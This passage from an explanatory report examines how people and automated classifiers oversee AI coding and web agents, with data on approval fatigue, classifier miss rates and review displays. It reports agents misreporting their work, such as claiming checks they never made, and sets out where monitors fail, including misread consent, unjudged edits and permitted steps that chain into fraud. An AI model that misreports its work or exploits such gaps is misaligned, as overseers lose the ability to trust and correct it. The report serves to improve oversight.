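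barely more than the software achieves alone. The six matter for another reason. If the testers had been as good with the commands that the software missed as with the rest, they would have stopped about 17 of those 116. They stopped six, so the commands that got past the software seem to have been harder for people too. A second reviewer adds most when they notice different things from the first, and these testers mostly did not.

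The testers caught about 17 per cent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts quickly may also have been the ones who clicked without reading. In that case, part of the fall reflects differences between testers.

The study has other weaknesses. Anthropic was evaluating a product it wanted customers to adopt. The testers had no code or data of their own at stake, and a developer who could lose a year's work might read more carefully. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result describes the group and can't show which individuals are good reviewers. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent, and Anthropic gives no false alarm rate from the study for either the testers or the software.

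Yan's participants, who had no technical background, stopped 60 per cent of unrequested actions when they decided on each one. They most often let through a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 of the 34 people approved. They stopped about 68 per cent of the others. They faced only 18 prompts, each describing the action in plain words, and more than a third of the actions were out of bounds. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that the 13.6 per cent figure reflects how people were asked, with many technical prompts and hardly any real danger, which is much like a normal day with a programming agent.

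Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check.

These are percentages of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, six of them seriously harmful. If the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6 per cent for manual and 2.4 per cent for automated, although the two modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. The comparison therefore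 agrees with the experiment but adds little independent support.

### The software that approves instead

Anthropic calls the automated check auto mode. The company made it the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and by November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead, as do edits to files inside the project. A classifier, also a language model, judges the rest. A fast filter that errs towards blocking checks each action, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive excuse cannot affect the decision.

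The classifier's false alarm rate was 0.4 per cent on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. At that rate, an agent that took 500 such actions in a day would trigger about two false alarms, each usually requiring one retry. The classifier missed 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. A request to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, is not consent to overwrite the project's history.

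Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by the safety organisation Apollo Research, the share of synthetic attacks the classifier missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, all 720 attempts to hijack the agent through hidden instructions failed.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger gaps in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, a study that Anthropic did not commission. They gave an early version 128 requests that deliberately left the scope or risk unclear, and it missed 81 per cent of the actions that exceeded the user's authority. One cause was that the classifier never saw edits inside the project, which made up 36.8 per cent of all actions that changed something. Even among the 160 actions it did judge, it missed 70.3 per cent of those that exceeded the user's authority and had a false alarm rate of 31.9 per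 cent. Ji and colleagues stress that their requests were much more ambiguous than ordinary work, so their figures do not contradict Anthropic's.

Wu, Chen and colleagues ran auto mode on 682 tasks in which a reasonable-looking request could lead to harm. Harm occurred in 14.8 per cent of them, compared with 19.7 per cent for an agent with no approval step. They used another company's model as the classifier, so the result tests the design more than Anthropic's product. Their main finding is that judging a command by its text has a built-in limit. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows an AI approver what changed, and keeps or discards the result. It cut harm to 6.7 per cent. On a second set of tasks, with the harm hidden inside a tool that the command called, harm occurred in 7.8 per cent with Caper and 62.7 per cent with auto mode.

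The programmer Simon Willison accepts that automated review is better than constant human approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he notes that the check allowed 11 per cent of planted commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts any such check could stop a malicious software package that a project's own instructions tell the agent to install. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm.

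### Watching live

Someone who watches an agent work can correct a misunderstanding that the agent would not have asked about. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people using a web-browsing agent on 400 tasks. People stepped in to correct mistakes, to get the agent past awkward web pages, and to express preferences they had not thought to mention. A participant might ask for toothpaste and specify the brand only after seeing the agent choose the wrong one.

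The participants supervised in very different ways. Some hardly ever intervened, some took over late in the task and finished it themselves, and others made brief corrections early and handed control back. Developers vary too. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave an agent, while the kind of work explained only 2.1 per cent. If a firm leaves the choice to individuals, how closely an agent is supervised will depend more on who launched it than on what it is doing.

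Someone supervising an agent by watching it has to watch for the whole run, and runs are getting longer. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the previous default. Nobody will watch a screen attentively for hours in case a single error appears, as we would expect from Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance. Following several agents at once is even harder.

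One response is to have the agent ask for help at the right moments. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when a user would step in, and users rated the resulting agents 36.8 per cent more useful. But people do not always intervene when they should, and an agent trained on a supervisor who overlooks a certain kind of error would learn not to ask about it. Live watching, by someone who can pause the agent at once, therefore seems best suited to short, unfamiliar or delicate tasks.

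### Auditing afterwards

An auditor can see the most, because both the result and the record exist by then. But the record can be very long. Passi and Singh describe a test in which five cooperating agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words. An auditor reading 250 words a minute would need about half an hour to get through the messages behind this one answer. The length of such records may help explain why only 20 per cent of the developers surveyed by Wu, Wermke and colleagues log or audit their agents' actions.

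Auditing can still repair harm if someone can reverse the action. Tests by Wu, Chen and colleagues included a system called YoloFS, which shows the agent what each command has changed and lets it undo the changes. The agent, rather than a person, did the checking. In tasks where the harm was deleted or overwritten files, it remained 35.3 per cent of the time, about half the rate without any approval. Undoing a command cannot retrieve a password that the agent has already sent to an outsider. In the wider set of tasks, which included leaked passwords and other data, the rate was 21.2 per cent, slightly higher than without approval.

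Audits also reveal patterns that no single decision would show, such as the insurer's 12 wrongly rejected leak claims. They work best on random samples of actions the agent was allowed to take, because blocked actions show only the problems the software already recognised.

### Replace, reserve or slow down

Software companies increasingly favour replacing routine approvals with automated checks. Cursor, another coding tool, launched a similar feature, and Gomes and McPeak of Cursor give the same reason as Anthropic, that people stop reading the prompts after enough of them. The case is strong for ordinary programming commands. Fatigue doesn't affect the classifier, and even if it missed 30 per cent of dangerous actions, it would do better than people who miss more than 80 per cent.

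Others would keep human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions. Singapore's guidance for agents recommends this, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical or security-sensitive code. But developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than others did, for six of the seven kinds of action in the survey, so importance alone does not make people attentive. Human approval is worth keeping only if the prompts are few and people can tell what they are approving.

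Passi and Singh want builders to add friction at chosen points, so that people can inspect, question or redirect the work before small errors grow. The agent might pause after a critical sub-task, or wait an hour before sending emails. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. Their preference doesn't show how many errors they caught.

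These positions conflict less than they appear to, because they suit different actions. Automated checks make sense for the hundreds of routine commands that nobody reads, and the time they save can go to a few slow, well-informed approvals. It would be a mistake to remove the routine prompts and put nothing in their place, because the software would then be a technical control with no supervisory arrangement around it.

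### Who sets the rules for the software

When software approves the actions, people still have to decide what it should allow, answer the cases it refers to them, and check whether its decisions were right. In Claude Code, Anthropic and its customers share the first task. Anthropic writes the fixed part of the classifier's instructions, including how to interpret a user's consent. Customers can edit which systems count as trusted, which actions to block and which exceptions to allow. More than twenty block rules are included by default. Administrators can also add rules that no user's request can override, fix the mode for the whole organisation or turn auto mode off.

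A firm that accepts the defaults has let its supplier write most of its approval policy, and the supplier can change that policy in an update. The deployer should therefore name an owner for the rules, who would approve exceptions, record which version of the check is running and retest it after each change. The owner should not be the developer whom the prompts interrupt, because that developer has a reason to widen the exceptions. The owner also should not automatically turn repeated approvals into standing permissions. Salerno and colleagues warn that a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue more than preference.

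Somebody must also be available to take over from the check. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person. If it cannot ask anyone, it stops. A firm that runs agents overnight has to decide who will look for halted jobs in the morning and who may restart them.

### Sorting actions before choosing a check

The owner of the rules can decide which actions need a person by working through them in order:

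1. List everything the agent's permissions allow, described by effect. "Sends money" is more useful than the name of a payment tool, and the list should include actions nobody expects.
2. For each action, establish who could undo it, how, and how quickly. Try it once. A backup that nobody has ever restored is not evidence that a deletion is reversible.
3. Estimate the worst plausible loss from one action and from a day of them, and note who would bear it.
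4. Ask whether the intended reviewer could tell a right request from a wrong one, using what is on the screen and in the time available. Show them a few of each.
5. Let reversible, low-stakes actions run and audit a sample. Put an automated check and a cap on frequent actions that could add up to a large loss. Keep human approval for irreversible or high-stakes actions that the reviewer can judge.
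6. If the stakes are high and the reviewer cannot judge the action, do not add a prompt. Delay the action, find a better-qualified reviewer, or take the permission away.

The insurer from the previous section might arrive at this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Worst plausible loss | Can the reviewer judge it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a customer for a missing document | Mostly, with a second message | Annoyance | Yes | Runs alone, with a weekly sample |
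| Pay a claim of up to £500 | Only if the customer returns the money | £500 each, £150,000 a day | Yes, with the claim and policy open | Automated check, daily cap, weekly sample |
| Reject a claim | Yes, until the letter goes out | A valid claim for £40,000 | Yes, if a loss adjuster reviews it | Adjuster approves |
| Change a customer's bank details | Yes, until the next payment | Every later payment to that customer | No, the request looks the same if a fraudster sent it | Hold until an employee has phoned the customer |
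| Send a claim file to an outside address | No | Private health and financial details | Rarely | Blocked; an employee sends it |

The £150,000 comes from the 300 claims a day that the agent settles without a person, at up to £500 each. The cap matters more than another approval step because no single payment would justify an adjuster's time, but a day of wrong payments would be a serious loss.

Sorting actions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action itself. If the insurer let the agent change bank details freely, a fraudster could have it change an account number on Monday and pay a £450 claim into the new account on Tuesday, and each step would pass on its own. The owner should therefore look for such combinations and write rules for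 them, such as holding any payment for a week after a change of account.

The owner should next work out, before the agent starts, how many approval requests each reviewer will receive in a day. The testers' 5 per cent catch rate after 50 prompts is a good reason to do this, though it doesn't show that 50 is a safe limit for other kinds of work. If there are too many requests, the insurer can narrow the agent's permissions or send it fewer cases, but asking the adjusters to read faster would recreate the problem.

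The sorting will change as evidence accumulates. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, propose expanding what an agent may do only where there is evidence that its authority has limits, that people can detect its failures and recover from them, and that human control works. To raise the £500 limit to £1,000, the insurer would need to know how many wrong payments its weekly samples had found and how much of the money it had recovered. A year without complaints would not be enough, since customers rarely complain about being overpaid.

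## Showing reviewers what they need to judge the work

The senior adjuster who samples the insurer's small payments has to work out what the agent did in each case. Most agents keep a trace, a record of the agent's plan, steps, tools and stated reasons, and reviewers usually see some version of it. Even a complete trace can be of little use to someone who has fifteen minutes and does not know which step to look at.

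### Ninety messages for one answer

In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) ran the test about presidents' birthplaces mentioned in the previous section, which produced 90 messages. They used Magentic-One, Microsoft's team of AI agents, in which one agent plans and directs the work and the others write code, run it, read files and browse the web. The agents gave the wrong answer, as they consistently did on this question. The correct cities are Braintree, Massachusetts, and Honolulu.

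A reviewer who read the whole log would still have to work out which message contained the mistake. The log follows the order the agents worked in, which is rarely the order in which a reviewer needs the facts. A table of the presidents' birthplaces, sorted from west to east, would let the reviewer check the answer in a minute or two.

Specialists have the same trouble. Epperson and colleagues interviewed five Microsoft developers who had built such systems. The developers saved all the messages to a text file and read it afterwards, but a single task could produce more than 100 messages, and they found it hard to see where things had gone wrong. Passi and Singh add that the relevant records are often scattered across plans, tool calls and memory, and that even a user who has all of them often can't tell why an agent chose a tool or relaxed a constraint.

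Much of an agent's trace has no bearing on its answer. For *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers spent about 20 hours labelling the 1,177 steps that web agents took in 96 tasks. Only about 25 per cent of the steps were needed to trace or verify the answer. The rest were mostly page loading, failed attempts and abandoned searches. Reviewers could therefore work from a shorter display, but a person or a tool would have to select the right steps.

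### Three studies of a web agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people review the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser. Its standard trace shows the plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

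In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed the estimate, but none of them arrived at the correct figure. Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

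The researchers then made three shorter displays by hand, each for a different set of finished tasks:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions;
- a written justification with links to screenshots, which they called Citation;
- a list of what had to be true for the answer to be right, together with the assumptions the agent had made, which they called Specification.

Participants recognised that the agent's answer was wrong in 9 of 23 judgments (39 per cent) with the flowchart, 12 of 23 (52 per cent) with Citation and 15 of 23 (65 per cent) with Specification. But Specification was the slowest, at nearly nine minutes a task compared with about six and a half for the others. The samples are small, and some of the gap may exist because one display happened to get easier tasks.

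Participants' explanations of their mistakes are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, the reason they gave most often was that the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this because it can show a sensible sequence of steps even when the agent didn't carry out each step properly. But people also felt lost without the process. They went back to the full trace eight times with Specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with Citation.

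The final study combined the two. Its display kept the full trace and added a list of assumptions and a list of requirements, with each requirement marked by a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross. Clicking an item took the reader to the relevant step and screenshot. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with the standard trace and four with the new display. Half of the answers were wrong.

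| | Standard trace | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) | 0.18 |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

The effect size here, called Hedges' *g*, is the difference between two averages divided by how much individual scores typically vary. For confidence after a missed error, the typical variation was about 1.34 points, so the calculation is

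$$\frac{4.82 - 3.64}{1.34} \approx 0.88,$$

which a correction for small samples reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.85 means that the average person who missed an error with the new display was more confident than about 80 per cent of those who missed one with the standard trace. The time saving was medium-sized, and the gain in accuracy was too small to count as meaningful.

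With so few people, all three estimates are rough. The data are consistent with an effect on accuracy anywhere from a moderate loss (−0.52) to a large gain (0.94). The range for the time saving includes zero. The range for confidence runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the direction of that effect is more certain than its size.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so on this evidence the new display did not improve the catch rate. Its overall accuracy was higher by two correct judgments because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the standard trace and none with the new display.

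The green ticks may explain some of the added confidence. The researchers placed them by hand but followed the agent's own record, so participants saw a tick even when the agent had wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. But they could use a web browser, and many simply redid the task, which may have hidden a real difference between the displays.

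Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and reopens them with the relevant parts highlighted. In a test with 14 people, those who reached the right answer took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 without it. Average confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. When the agent was wrong, participants found the right answer in 19 of 28 cases with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, and the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant. Better displays seem to save time, and at those speeds a reviewer could handle nearly 30 per cent more cases in an hour. There is little evidence yet that they help reviewers catch more errors per case.

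### Confident and wrong

If reviewers can become more confident without becoming more accurate, their feeling of having checked properly is a weak safeguard. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent that the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks and contained an obvious error that made the supplied checks fail in another two. In the other two, it contained a silent defect, which broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

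Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 per cent). After 34 of the 43 misses (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round of three tasks, average confidence was 4.3 when they had fixed the defect and 4.1 when they had missed it. A manager would therefore learn almost nothing about whether reviewers had fixed a defect by asking how sure they were.

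Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, averaging 4.1 for the defects they fixed and 3.5 for those they missed. But these ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people use the scale differently. Time was a better sign. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 on tasks where they did not, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. On the tasks where they fixed the defect, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking.

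Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. How often participants used AI agents had no detectable relation to how many defects they fixed. These results support choosing reviewers who know the work over those who know the tool. But participants rated their own skill, and there were only six beginners, who fixed two defects in total, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed eight.

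### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues went through the messages, test runs and edits in each of the 71 cases to see how far the checking got:

| How far the participant got | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
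| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without such a targeted check. The largest drop is between the first two rows. Nearly everyone checked something, but many only reran the example they had been given or asked the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the code had to add up what each gym member owed, but the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To find the error, a participant had to enter, say, a charge of 50 and a refund of 50, and know that the total should be zero. Rerunning the example would not necessarily reveal it, and neither would testing a cancelled charge, a sensible test of a different rule. In five cases across all the tasks, participants had similar evidence of an error in front of them but did not see what it meant, so more information on the screen would not have helped them.

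The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed 75 per cent of the refund errors but only one of 12 errors in a task about class timetables, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back.

A visible failure seemed to sharpen people's attention, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases (50 per cent) when it came directly after a task with a visible failure, but in 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. If this holds in general, a reviewer who has just caught an agent's mistake may return to their usual level of attention after a single good result.

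That comparison is the weakest in the study, and the researchers call the finding suggestive. The 11 cases came from only six people, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about 5 per cent of the time. The researchers also tested many other relationships, so one or two such results would be unsurprising. Participants fixed 39 per cent of silent defects that came before a visible failure and 40 per cent of those that came after, so seeing a failure made almost no difference on average. The published counts are also slightly inconsistent, because 40 per cent of the 35 later cases is 14, but the fixes reported for the two groups add up to 13. A difference of one case matters when the smaller group has only 11.

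The main result is better supported. Even if we treat the 71 cases as independent, which they are not quite, the true detection rate for these tasks could plausibly be between 29 and 51 per cent, so people miss about half of the defects or more. But the figure describes only these defects and these people. The tasks were short, nobody's own project was at risk, and one participant said that the stakes had felt too low to justify more effort. The finding most likely to apply elsewhere is that people who missed a defect usually felt confident.

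After the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had performed, participants fixed 51 per cent of silent defects, up from 28 per cent. They checked no more often than before, but more of their checks exposed the defect, and they more often recognised it. Their confidence hardly changed. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

### A plot that an expert can check

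A good display makes the relevant check easy for someone who knows the subject. Passi and Singh saw one during fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. An agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the leg is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. Before trusting any labels, the lead researcher looked at a plot with two lines showing the positions of the left and right front legs over a couple of seconds.

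A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so one line should rise as the other falls. If the lines rise and fall together, something went wrong before the labelling began. The researcher could see this at a glance, without reading anything the agent had written.

A second plot showed the leg's speed, with a dotted line at the threshold for movement. The leg counts as planted below the line and moving above it. The researcher accepted that a trained classifier could also produce valid labels, but a person can see the threshold and compare it with the curve. Shading marked the periods when the fly was walking, because the labels are meaningless while it stands still or grooms itself.

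These plots work because they show the data itself and the expert already knows a fact about flies that the data must fit. Someone without that knowledge would see two wavy lines and could not tell whether they were right. Each plot also helps only with the check it was made for. The leg plot follows one fly, for example, so it would not reveal that an agent had used one fly to represent the whole group.

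It can also hide the counting error described earlier, which shifts every label by one frame. The legs still alternate and the shading still looks right. If the camera recorded 100 frames a second, the shift would be a hundredth of a second, or half a per cent of the width of a two-second plot, which nobody would see. The laboratory would need a separate check, such as running the agent's code on a short file whose frames somebody has already labelled by hand.

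Passi and Singh recommend transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning that builders should pick out the cues that let a user recognise a failure in time to act. The leg plot is a good model, but an expert in the field had to decide what to plot. A supplier that sells one agent to laboratories, insurers and law firms cannot make that choice for all of them, so each deployer's own experts will have to design part of the display.

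### Requirements and assumptions

In any field, a display can list what must be true for the work to be right. Somebody can write most of the list before the agent starts, which gives the reviewer a standard that the agent did not choose. The agent's assumptions are harder to list in advance because many arise during the run. In the aquarium task, the agent assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents could get a different price, and only two of the 12 participants noticed.

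Participants liked the lists of requirements and assumptions and found errors faster with them, but this is only modest evidence for using them. A list can also reassure people without good reason. One participant in the final Microsoft study accepted an answer because the plan, the requirements and the assumptions all "make sense to me". A list of assumptions may also be short because the software that compiled it overlooked some. A firm should show a tick only where something other than the agent's word supports it, and otherwise leave the box for the reviewer to fill in.

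A firm also should not choose a display based on reviewers' preferences. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, showed 50 people six ways of laying out a model's reasoning on short problems. The most popular layout presented a plan, followed by the steps that carried it out. With that layout, participants wrongly saw errors in 19 per cent of correct solutions and identified the step with a planted error 57 per cent of the time. With a plain step-by-step account, the figures were 8 per cent and 95 per cent.

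This seems to conflict with the Microsoft research, where the structured display did best of the three, but the solutions that Lim and colleagues used had only about four steps. A reviewer can easily read that many in order, but is unlikely to want to read 90 messages. A sensible compromise is to use requirements and assumptions to guide the reviewer to the right part of the trace, then show the steps there plainly and in order.

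### Evidence beyond the agent's own account

An agent's stated reasons are also text it generated, and they may not describe what determined its actions. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their behaviour, including reports that concealed failures. Passi and Singh think an agent's explanation of why it acted is a poor basis for an audit.

An agent may misreport its work even when its answer is right. *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes an agent that had to identify an essay. In its final report, the agent gave the right title but also claimed to have independently verified all the constraints, which the record did not support. Someone who checked only the title would have passed the report and might have trusted the same assurance next time. In the first Microsoft study, a participant read in the log that the agent had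 added three items to a restaurant order, but the browser showed that it had added two.

The remedy is to show reviewers the order page itself. HANSEL does this by reopening web pages with the agent's search terms and filters still in place. In one task, the agent was supposed to find the cheapest student apartment in Detroit but searched in Highland Park, and a reviewer could see the wrong location in the search box. The agent's stated reasons are still worth keeping because they can help reviewers decide where to look, and a mismatch between a reason and the page is a warning sign.

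Showing reviewers the evidence has limits too. HANSEL uses a language model to choose the pages. It missed about one in seven of those that the researchers considered evidence, and about one in five of the pages it chose were not evidence. Even a perfect selection would show only what the agent looked at, and one participant in the Microsoft research pointed out that other sources might disagree. Citations can also mislead reviewers. The dermatology physicians described earlier gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. Reviewers therefore need the time and access to look things up for themselves.

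### What the agent did not check

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people on flawed chains of reasoning and found that omissions were the hardest errors to detect. A trace makes omissions even harder to notice because it lists what the agent did, so skipped steps don't appear in it.

A display can mark such gaps by listing the documents that the agent never opened, the requirements that no test covered, and the facts that it looked for and could not find. Participants in the Microsoft research asked for the last of these, and one ranked Specification first because it showed what the agent had failed to find. In HANSEL, an empty list of evidence reveals a gap. When an agent had to name the nearest wheelchair-accessible bar to a museum in Philadelphia, it answered from "domain knowledge" without relying on any web page, so the list was empty.

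Dissanayake and colleagues also suggest highlighting untested requirements, but they did not try it, so nobody yet knows how much it would raise the catch rate. An agent leaves many things unchecked, and reviewers will ignore a long list just as they ignore frequent permission prompts. The list should therefore cover only the written requirements and the documents in the file, although it will then miss anything nobody thought to require.

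For the insurer, all this could fit on one screen. Take one of the leak claims from the earlier example, which the agent proposes to reject because the customer noticed the leak "a few days ago". The adjuster might see this:

| Item | What the adjuster sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The policy covers burst pipes but not gradual leaks | The policy, entered by the insurer |
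| Assumption | A leak noticed a few days ago must have been gradual | The agent |
| Evidence | The customer's full message and photographs | The original files |
| Not checked | The plumber's report, attached but never opened | The software's log of opened files |

The assumption is clearly doubtful once it is written down, but the agent may not recognise it as an assumption, in which case it would leave that row blank. The last row is more reliable because the software can fill it in by comparing the attachments with the files the agent opened. That row should come first on the screen, with a link to the report. The adjuster must still read the report and know enough about plumbing to tell a burst pipe from a slow leak.

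## Testing whether the oversight works

The insurer can put the plumber's unopened report at the top of the adjuster's screen, but it has to test adjusters to know whether they read the report. It could hide a wrongful rejection among the day's real cases and see whether anyone stops it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, recommend planting such errors where natural ones are too rare to supply a test. Programmers have long planted faults in software to check their tests, and nuclear plants have long put reactor operators through simulated abnormal events.

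### Running a test

1. Define the errors that matter by the harm they do, such as rejecting a valid leak claim, and decide how soon a reviewer must catch one. The result will apply only to the kinds of error in the test.
2. Take cases whose right answer an expert has established independently, and change one thing in some of them. Leave the others correct, to measure false alarms.
3. Make sure that a seeded error can't do harm. If an adjuster approves a seeded rejection, the software must hold back the letter. Somebody outside the review team should keep the list of seeded cases.
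4. Mix the cases into the normal queue, on the usual screen and at the usual pace.
5. Record each catch, each false alarm, the time taken and the reviewer's reason.
6. Check whether the intervention repaired the harm.
7. Repeat the test with new cases, at fixed intervals and whenever the agent, the screen or the caseload changes.

*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI judgment in science, also plants a single known change in a verified reference, then compares neutral instructions with an explicit request to audit the work. The same comparison would help the insurer explain a poor score. If adjusters find the wrongful rejection when told to look for mistakes but miss it in the normal queue, they have the knowledge and probably lack time or attention.

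The reviewer's reason is worth recording because a reviewer who distrusts everything will reject some errors by luck. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tests language models as overseers, therefore counts a "right-reason hit" only when the overseer names the criterion that the output violated. The time spent checking is also worth recording because it can exceed the time the agent saves. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall of George Washington University imagines an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then needs 11 hours to verify them.

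The insurer needs to rehearse repairing the agent's mistakes. Rejecting a letter before it goes out prevents the harm, but pausing the agent after it has sent 40 letters only limits it. The insurer can run the agent on dummy claims and measure how long an adjuster takes to stop it, how many letters go out in the meantime, and how many of those claims the staff manage to reopen. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control.

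Reviewers who work alongside an automated check need to be tested both with the check running and without it. Gan and Gan simulate organisations that cut back on practice as their software improves. The organisation with the best software detects 99.3 per cent of errors while the software works and 21.5 per cent when it first fails. With the weakest software, the figures are 86.8 and 75 per cent. These figures come from a model, not real staff, but a firm that tests only with the software running can't tell how far its own detection rate would fall if the software failed.

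Oversight also needs to be tested again when the agent improves. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) reports that stricter security settings left fewer false matches for people to check, but at the strictest setting, the share of false matches that reviewers caught fell by more than half. The mistakes that a better system still makes seem to be ones that people also find hard. Catch rates also differed between face recognition programs of similar accuracy, so a firm that changes supplier can't rely on its old test result.

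Nuclear power offers a model for testing at fixed intervals. In the United States, every licensed reactor operator must pass an operating test each year. Operators must also work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licence active. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before resuming their duties.

### Catching more or objecting more

A reviewer can raise their catch rate simply by objecting more often. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, therefore separates a reviewer's ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones from their decision threshold, meaning how suspicious an output must look before they object. The usual index of ability is called *d′* ("d-prime"):

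$$d' = z(\text{catch rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

Here *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 5 per cent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who catches half of all errors with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent has a *d′* of 1.645. The table shows how that reviewer's results change as the threshold moves, for an invented day of 2,000 actions, 20 of them harmful.

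| When the reviewer objects | False alarm rate | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only when almost certain | 1% | 25% | 5 | 20 |
| When fairly sure | 5% | 50% | 10 | 99 |
| At any doubt | 20% | 79% | 16 | 396 |

The reviewer's ability is the same in every row. Whether 396 needless objections are acceptable depends on what each one leads to, which may be a second glance or a week's delay to a customer's payment. Managers should choose the threshold and tell the reviewers, who will otherwise each choose their own. To catch 90 per cent of errors while keeping false alarms at 5 per cent, the reviewer would need a *d′* of 2.93, and moving the threshold doesn't change *d′*.

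### Checking everything or checking the riskiest actions

Suppose the firm with 2,000 actions a day can either glance at all of them or sort them by risk and examine the top 100 properly. All the inputs below are invented except the 13.6 per cent, which is the share of planted commands that Anthropic's paid testers stopped.

| | Review everything | Review the 100 riskiest |
|---|---|---|
| Time per action | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
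| Total time per day | 16.7 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Harmful actions that reach a reviewer | 20 | 15 |
| Catch rate | 13.6% | 60% |
| Harmful actions stopped | 3 | 9 |
| Harmful actions that get through | 17 | 11 |

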